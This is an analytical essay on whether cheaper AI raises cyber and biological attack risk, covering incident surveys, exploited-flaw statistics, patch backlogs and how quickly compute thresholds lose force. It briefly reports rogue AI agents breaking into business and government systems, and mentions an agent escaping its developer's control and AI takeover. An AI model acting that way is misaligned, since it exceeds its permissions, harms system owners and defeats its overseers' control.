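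An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw to get into a network, but a single flaw rarely gives them the whole network. If a network has 20 exploitable flaws and its owner has a 95% chance of fixing each one in time, the chance of fixing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per flaw, it is about 82%. But defenders can also catch an attacker during the break-in. If it takes ten steps and each has an 80% chance of going unnoticed, the attacker gets through all ten unnoticed about 11% of the time. That protection disappears if nobody is watching, as in the Zero Energy test.

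### Incidents since Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed US adults that month and again in September. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

Official statistics miss the many scams that victims don't report, but surveys can count them. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) describes two surveys in which few scam victims had told the federal government or local police. In one of the surveys, many victims thought a report wouldn't help them get their money back.

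A poll can still miss a large rise in the number of victims. Two polls of 2,000 people each would probably not detect a rise from 10% to 11%, which in the United States would mean more than two million extra victims. Scams were also already very common. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found in a spring 2026 survey of 4,682 adults that 17% had lost money to a scam at some point.

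The timing matters more. Fable 5 has safeguards against hacking, so its launch didn't let criminals freely use a model of that strength. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, only weeks before the second poll. The poll is therefore decent evidence that a closed model with safeguards didn't cause a wave of attacks on ordinary people, but almost no evidence about open-weight models.

It also covers people but not organisations. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that rogue agents from four AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into hundreds of business and government systems in 2026. Someone whose records were on one of those systems might never find out about the break-in.

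Published reports of attacks involving AI have risen. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 attacks between January and 17 November 2026 in which the attackers used AI or credible evidence suggests they did, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 in 2025. Some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for AI, and the tracker can't include attacks that nobody wrote about. Its figures are consistent with the poll, because a few hundred attacks, many of them on companies, wouldn't change the answers of a national sample.

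Attackers may also need time to adopt new tools, but many were using AI before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Terrorists may be slower to adopt AI. An article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center argues that they have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology to sophisticated inventions. If that's right, falling prices will speed up adoption only once the models are also reliable. But Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, writes that Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and in its daily operations.

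### More flaws, and a steady share exploited

CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, has grown much faster than the number of flaws that attackers are known to use. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The exploited share has stayed near 1.4%.

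In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) calculates the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period by the number of flaws published in the same period. The two groups overlap only partly, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. The 1.4% is therefore not the chance that attackers will eventually exploit a flaw published this year.

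In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its list, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew 45%, so the ratio of exploited to published flaws fell even though the number of exploited flaws rose. A steady ratio after that could still mean a sharp rise in exploitation. The mid-November figure, 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, is about 1,400. If it uses the same calculation, attackers began exploiting far more flaws in the second half of the year than in the first.

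Garrity's fairest comparison counts flaws that were attacked within 31 days of publication. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 were, close to the comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Delays in discovering attacks distort this comparison less because each group had the same 31 days. It suggests that attackers weren't yet turning new flaws into attacks on a larger scale, though the data also end before GLM-5.3.

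Another of his figures points the other way. Among flaws that attackers did exploit, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Attackers may have become faster, but a large increase in new flaws would lower the median anyway, because more of the flaws available to attack would be recent.

Garrity also found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery (1.3%). He concludes that flaws found by AI are no more likely to be exploited than others, and that giving defenders advanced models currently helps them more than it helps attackers. The first conclusion applies only to flaws that somebody reported. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret, and investigators who later discover the attack may be unable to tell how the criminal found the flaw.

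The growth of the catalogue doesn't measure how much AI has improved either. Epoch AI (2026) notes that more people have been looking for flaws and that the count leaves out undisclosed ones.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Large software companies are releasing more fixes. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders access to its strongest models. In an update on the project, Anthropic writes that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches.

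These numbers show that a rich company can repair its own products very quickly, but they don't cover whether customers have installed the repairs. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, as summarised by Tenable (2026), found that the median time to patch had risen from 32 days to 43, and that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. Garrity reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

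A published fix can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's published fixes into attacks for about $1,000 each. As these attacks get cheaper to develop, each additional patch puts anyone who installs it late at risk.

Open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers, has a more serious backlog. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found, mostly in open-source projects. The mailing-list host Openwall (2026) preserved the company's first totals, from May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted the entries again after an update in late August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gave VulnCheck's figures for November.

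| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Late August 2026 | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| November 2026 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The last two rows leave out reports that Anthropic withdrew or marked as duplicates. The share for November is low partly because Anthropic had only recently sent many of the reports. The ledger may also be missing some fixes. In August Anthropic reported 421 fixes on its dashboard, twice as many as Garrity could find in the ledger, and he suspects that nobody had checked the records properly.

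Even the higher figure implies that maintainers would need roughly four years to clear the 4,866 reports still open in November. That estimate assumes they keep up the pace of about 24 fixes a week that took the total from 97 in May to 421 in late August. Some of the open reports will turn out to be wrong, which shortens the list, but maintainers still have to spend time checking them. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and curl's maintainer confirmed one.

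Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws listed in a later version of Anthropic's dashboard, and had confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 1,862 flaws to maintainers after this review and another 3,225 directly, with a warning that these might include false alarms. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. Cheaper inference would produce more candidates without adding reviewers, unless models become reliable enough to do the review as well.

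The models also overrate the severity of flaws. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An overworked maintainer therefore can't rely on the model's rating to decide what to fix first.

The danger of the backlog depends on whether attackers find the same flaws. If they do, each fix removes a flaw they could have used. If software has so many flaws that two searches rarely find the same ones, fixing a few thousand achieves less. There is some overlap, since maintainers had already patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. This is encouraging evidence that fixing flaws helps, but it also means that anyone with a similar model could probably find some of the unfixed ones.

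### Why biology may be different

People can't be protected against a new disease as quickly as software can be updated. The fastest vaccines ever developed for a new disease, those against COVID-19, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation after a large trial. The vaccines were designed quickly, but trials and manufacturing took most of the time, and cheaper inference does little to shorten those steps.

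Laboratory work slows attackers too, and for now that delay is probably a better defence than anything governments could build in a few months, but AI could shorten it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from CNAS, an American think tank, that AI could help non-state groups obtain biological agents sooner by working out why an experiment failed. Such help could matter more than textbook facts to a novice working alone, who has no experienced colleague to ask.

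How much models help novices is uncertain. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help, but the warning concerned known threats. A model that answers questions well may still not get a beginner through months of laboratory work. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* also expresses less certainty about biological terrorism than about other kinds.

The same paper divides the expected harm from terrorism into how often groups try, how often they succeed and how severe a success is. If groups make ten attempts in a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, it would rise to 0.4. In hacking, a fourfold rise in successful attacks would show up in the data within months, and defenders could react. In biology, there might be nothing to count until the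 first success, which could be a catastrophe. Flat incident figures are therefore much less reassuring about biology than about hacking.

### Predictions about the first major attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard, tries to identify the mistakes that would lead to such an attack. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Casper told Pazzanese that the paper counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use the same thresholds.

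In the interview, he said he expects the harm to come through biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that developers and government institutes already test. He also expects the model to be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards.

The second prediction fits the evidence that simple tricks defeat the safeguards on open models. An attack that used a well-protected closed model would prove it wrong, but only if somebody had judged the safeguards beforehand, because almost any safeguards will look poor after a successful attack. Published results from attempts to break safeguards, like those for GLM-5.3, would make the prediction easier to test.

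The definition also excludes a ransomware gang that did $2 billion of damage for profit, and an AI agent that escaped its developer's control. And AI's effect on terrorism might never be one dramatic event. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that it will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. That forecast and the Belfer Center's could both come true, since years of slightly better propaganda wouldn't rule out a single large attack.

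### Where a few months is enough

Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. That is probably enough time for a company that makes a browser or runs a cloud service. It can scan its own code with the best closed model, write the fixes and install many of them without asking its customers to do anything. Even customers who take the median 43 days to install a fix would finish before an open model caught up, as long as the company wrote the fix early in those four to seven months.

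Volunteer projects with a four-year backlog can't prepare in seven months. They need more reviewers, or a way to pick out the few flaws that matter most. Many other organisations face similar delays, and Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) points to old systems, patching backlogs and complicated dependence on suppliers. For example, a hospital may own a scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues fixes. The hospital could disconnect the scanner from the internet within a few months, but replacing it could take years.

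Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues more generally that a lag of about six months limits the danger from open models, because the leading closed models, if they are safe, will have that time to warn people and prepare. This argument concerns AI takeover rather than human misuse, but like Toner's adaptation buffer, it depends on defences being ready in time.

In biology, six months is enough time to improve the safeguards on closed models, and perhaps for companies that sell synthetic DNA to start checking more of their orders. The fastest vaccines took about twice as long, and that work started with a known virus. Stockpiles of protective equipment and factories that can produce vaccines quickly have to exist before the capability spreads, so governments would need to pay for them years before knowing whether anyone would attack.

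## Whether training a given capability gets cheaper at the same rate

A limit on training compute could give governments some of those years, but only while training a dangerous capability takes more compute than the limit allows. How long that lasts depends on how fast the compute needed falls. Researchers' estimates range from about twofold to 60-fold a year, and Epoch AI's price data aren't enough to determine which is right.

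### How prices fall while training gets no cheaper

A developer might train a model with 10^25 FLOP and sell its answers for $1 each, then a year later train a smaller model on far more text and sell equally good answers for 10 cents. The price would have fallen tenfold, but the training would have cost more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute, so the smaller model would have needed between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

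Training smaller models for longer could explain a good part of the price decline. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If developers used all of that growth this way, then by the same rule inference would get 2.2 to 5 times cheaper every year without any new ideas. Developers also want stronger models, so the real contribution must be smaller.

Better serving software and thinner profit margins lower the price of using a model but not the cost of training one. Distillation also makes answers cheaper, but someone has to train the stronger model first. The two rates are related because better algorithms can reduce both the price of use and the cost of training.

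Estimates of efficiency gains in training and inference are similar once the effect of better chips is removed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that work out at 2.8-, 3- and 4-fold a year, one of them for training and another based on the prices of open-weight models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this kind of agreement as a sign that both methods measure the same progress. That seems too generous, because the inference figure still includes savings from distillation and longer training, which use extra training compute.

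### From threefold to 60-fold

For a couple of years, the usual estimate was that training became three times as efficient each year. That estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and co-authors, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, and found a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study.

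Ho has since criticised his own method for assuming that every developer had equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate might therefore be much slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried again with a single capability scale built from 38 benchmarks and 179 models. They assumed that:

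capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of a developer's algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

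The answer depends heavily on k, which is estimated from just 12 models. The yearly fall is fourfold using only the LLaMA 2 models and 20-fold using only the LLaMA 3.1 models.

The 60-fold figure comes from a more direct method that Aaron Scher of MIRI used in 2025. For each level of performance, he found the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it, then fitted a line through them, much as Adamczewski did with prices. The compute needed falls about 60-fold a year in a weighted average of the lines, and 16-fold in the median. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

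Each of these lines is based on a handful of models, and some give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year, but Grok 4 was probably just an inefficient model.

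Some of the measured decline may also be a one-off. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Scher's data cover roughly two years, so a single tenfold jump would account for a factor of about 3.2 a year. Without it, the 16-fold yearly decline would be about fivefold, and the 60-fold decline about 19-fold. Part of the gain from reasoning models also comes from using more compute to answer each question, so it isn't a pure saving.

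In the same 2026 essay, Ho guesses that, counting all training, the requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. He adds that he might give a different figure on another day.

| Estimate | How it was made | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho's 2024 study | Statistical model, pretraining only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retrained old and new designs at small scale, then extrapolated | 2.1-fold | – |
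| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale, distilled models left out | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Least compute used to reach each score | 16-fold (median), 60-fold (weighted) | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgement, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are 95% intervals and others 80%, but tenfold a year is a reasonable working figure for the last few years. The threefold estimate leaves out most of what developers have learned to do after pretraining, and the 60-fold estimate depends on a few steep trend lines. A simple comparison also supports a yearly gain of at least a few-fold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Epoch AI estimates from this difference that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

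The best guess for training, tenfold, is close to Epoch AI's 13-fold figure for prices. Anyone who mistook the price figure for a training figure would therefore have a reasonable estimate but be much too sure of it.

### Catching up and moving ahead

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly developers learn to reproduce a known capability with less compute. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion care more about how far the leading developers could advance with the computers they already have.

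Ho and colleagues' data suggest that better algorithms and data supplied slightly more than half of the best models' progress. These models gained about 0.55 points a year on the study's capability scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, they would have gained about 0.3.

Catching up is easier because a follower knows that the capability is achievable, may be able to read how it was achieved, and can train on the leader's answers. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Training on a leader's answers, known as distillation, helps a follower approach the leader but doesn't by itself let anyone surpass the best existing model. The spread of a dangerous capability depends on the catch-up rate, which is probably the faster of the two.

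Whether small developers can catch up as quickly as large ones depends on where the gains come from. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold improvement by retraining small models with and without individual innovations. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold improvement.

They then trained models of several sizes and found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gains more over its predecessor, the LSTM, as models get larger. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolated to the scale of large models in 2023, the combined gain from all the changes is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the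 amount of training text.

If that is right, someone training on a few chips benefits much less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates suggest. A cap on large training runs would also stay effective for longer, because developers would never reach the scale at which some new methods help. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

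However, the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the results are extrapolated to roughly 10^23, about 100,000 times as much compute. The experiments also didn't test better training data, which the paper estimates gave a gain of threefold or less.

Data may matter much more than that. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compared changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 with changes in training text. GPT-2 was trained on about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 anyone could download far larger collections, filtered by programs that predict which pages will improve a model. On what Patel and Han call a naive reading of their result, better data explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is consistent with this, finding a gain of only about 1.6-fold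 a year when data and model size stay fixed.

This affects who benefits, because a follower needs a lot of compute to use a design that works best at large scale but can download a better collection of text. Gundlach and colleagues' reassuring conclusion about small developers therefore holds only if the important data stay private or also work best at scale.

### Whether to count the teacher

DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests within months of o1's release. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives what it calls a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1. If both numbers are right, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between two models with similar scores on those tests.

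Distillation may explain some of these gaps. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that training on a stronger model's answers can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by more for a narrow one. Only about 4 billion tokens of text were needed to distil R1 into other models. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1. The developer still needs a good model to start from, and training that model takes far more compute than the distillation.

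One response is to add the teacher's compute to the student's. Part of the student's ability comes from the teacher's training, so leaving that compute out understates the total needed to produce the student. In Epoch AI's example, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model. The EU counts compute used for that kind of generation, but GPT-4o, which wrote the data, had its own much larger training run.

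Yet the sum of the teacher's and student's compute would be a poor guide to what the student can do. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, not far above guessing. Adding the teacher's compute would give the smaller student a count above 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. A company that distils from a competitor's closed model also usually doesn't know the teacher's compute.

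Whether to count the teacher model's training depends on what the number is for. For estimating how soon others can copy a capability, it makes sense to leave the teacher out, because it already exists. An estimate of what a developer could achieve under a ban and without access to stronger models has to include the teacher. For a legal threshold, regulators could count the student alone but require its developer to disclose which models it learned from. They would then know which small models to test, without treating every weak student as a frontier model.

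Scher's higher figures include distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out of their sixfold estimate. The higher figures are therefore more relevant where followers have access to a strong teacher model.

### When a copy falls below the threshold

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed for it falls g-fold a year. The number of years until someone can reach it with a smaller amount of compute is:

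t = ln(10^26 / smaller amount) / ln(g)

For the EU's threshold of 10^25, this is ln(10) / ln(g). The table also covers MIRI's proposed ban at 10^24 and two hidden projects, each running its chips at half their peak speed for a year. MIRI would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring.

| Compute available | 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 13-fold (illustration) | 60-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
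| EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| MIRI's ban, 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Sixteen H100s for a year, 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.5 years | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| One H100 for a year, 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 8.0 years | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The 13-fold column assumes that training gets cheaper as fast as inference has, but Epoch AI didn't measure whether it does. California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, so a capability that first appears at that level would fall below them almost immediately, as soon as training became any more efficient. A capability that first appears at 10^27 FLOP would fall below them after the time shown in the first row.

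The lower rows assume that the same rate continues over several tenfold reductions, which is doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest slower progress at small scale, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. A narrow ability, such as finding one kind of software flaw, might survive much more shrinking.

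*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses a range of 3- to 60-fold. It argues that when a capability falls below the legal threshold, a government can lower the threshold, at least while all the necessary chips are in data centres it monitors. Once small, unmonitored groups of chips are enough, lowering the threshold achieves little because nobody can see who breaks the rule. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

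A threshold in dollars erodes faster because chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI's figure for computing performance per dollar is a 49% yearly gain, so the cost of training a fixed capability falls by g × 1.49 a year. This is how long it takes for a capability that first cost $1 billion to cost $100 million, the figure in the abandoned California and New York tests, next to the time for a tenfold fall in compute:

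| Fall in compute per year | Tenfold fall in compute | Tenfold fall in cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 18 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 10 months |
| 13-fold (illustration) | 11 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 6 months |

Cheaper chips shorten the wait a lot if algorithms improve slowly, but hardly at all if algorithms improve quickly. These costs cover only the final training run. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so the cost of a follower's whole programme may stay above a dollar threshold for longer than the cost of training its best model. That matters only if the law counts experiments. SB 1047's cost test was based on the cost of training the model.

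### More models above the same line

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers more ordinary commercial models but stops covering new copies of an older capability. If the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP when a capability first appears and grows fivefold a year, it will use 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year later. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a copy of the capability will by then take only 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then be 50 times lower than the largest run but still too high to catch the copy.

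If progress is slower, the gap is wider by the time a copy needs only 10^25 FLOP. At threefold a year, that takes 2.1 years, and by then the largest run would use almost 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, with the number roughly doubling every year. Kumar and Manning forecast a similar increase above the EU's lower threshold. Neither count includes models that do the same things with less compute, so a regulator can't use either forecast to judge how many developers have a given capability.

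Somewhat fewer ordinary models would cross a dollar threshold than a fixed compute threshold, but a larger share of dangerous copies would stay under it. The cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, while their compute grows fivefold, and a fixed sum buys more FLOP every year. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. After two years of cheaper chips, it would buy about 3.2 × 10^26.

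Even the present count is partly guesswork, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI compiled *Models over 1e25 FLOP* by looking for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above the threshold, such as the original GPT-4, and then estimating their compute where it could. As training becomes more efficient, this kind of search turns up more models that are below the threshold, because a much smaller run can now reach a score that once required 10^25 FLOP.

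### What small models gain from longer reasoning

Ruiloba Portilla found that a model below the threshold can partly make up for its smaller training run by reasoning for longer, until its scores stop rising. His comparison of two OpenAI models shows where longer reasoning helps least.

The models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, came out on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each improved when it reasoned for longer. The larger model scored higher at every token count. It also gained about five times as much from additional reasoning on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on an easier test of tool use.

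So longer reasoning seems to help small models most on tasks they can almost do already. That supports the use of thresholds, since governments worry most about long and difficult attacks. However, the evidence comes from only one pair of models, and each slope is based on two settings of reasoning effort.

Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in every period he examined, but newer models generally keep improving for more tokens before they reach one. He didn't test letting a model make many separate attempts and keep the one that works. That method would suit hacking better than biology, because a computer can check each hacking attempt.

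The price of inference affects a rule about training here because a model with a tenth of the training compute may need 25 times as much inference to do the same task. If inference prices fall 13-fold a year, then after about 15 months the weaker model would do the task for what the stronger model costs today. Someone who runs a private copy and benefits only from better chips and algorithms, which lower the cost 4.6-fold a year, would wait just over two years.

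### Faster than the rules can change

The EU could in principle change its threshold within a year. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall threefold on the old estimate and tenfold on Ho's latest guess. A new threshold based on today's models would therefore be too high by the time it took effect. The regulator would have to set it lower, and the difference between the two estimates determines whether the new rule covers one small developer or dozens.

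The EU has kept its 10^25 FLOP threshold for much longer. Suppose a capability took exactly 10^25 FLOP to train in mid-2024. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a developer could now reproduce it with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If it fell tenfold a year, the developer would need about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

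California will be even slower unless its legislature moves quickly. The first official recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, and a law passed that year would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. Over two years, the compute needed to train a given capability falls 9-fold at the slower rate and 100-fold at the faster one. If South Korea amended its threshold in the roughly four months it took to write its decree, the compute needed would fall only about 1.4-fold to 2.2-fold in that time, which is less than the uncertainty in most estimates of a model's capabilities.
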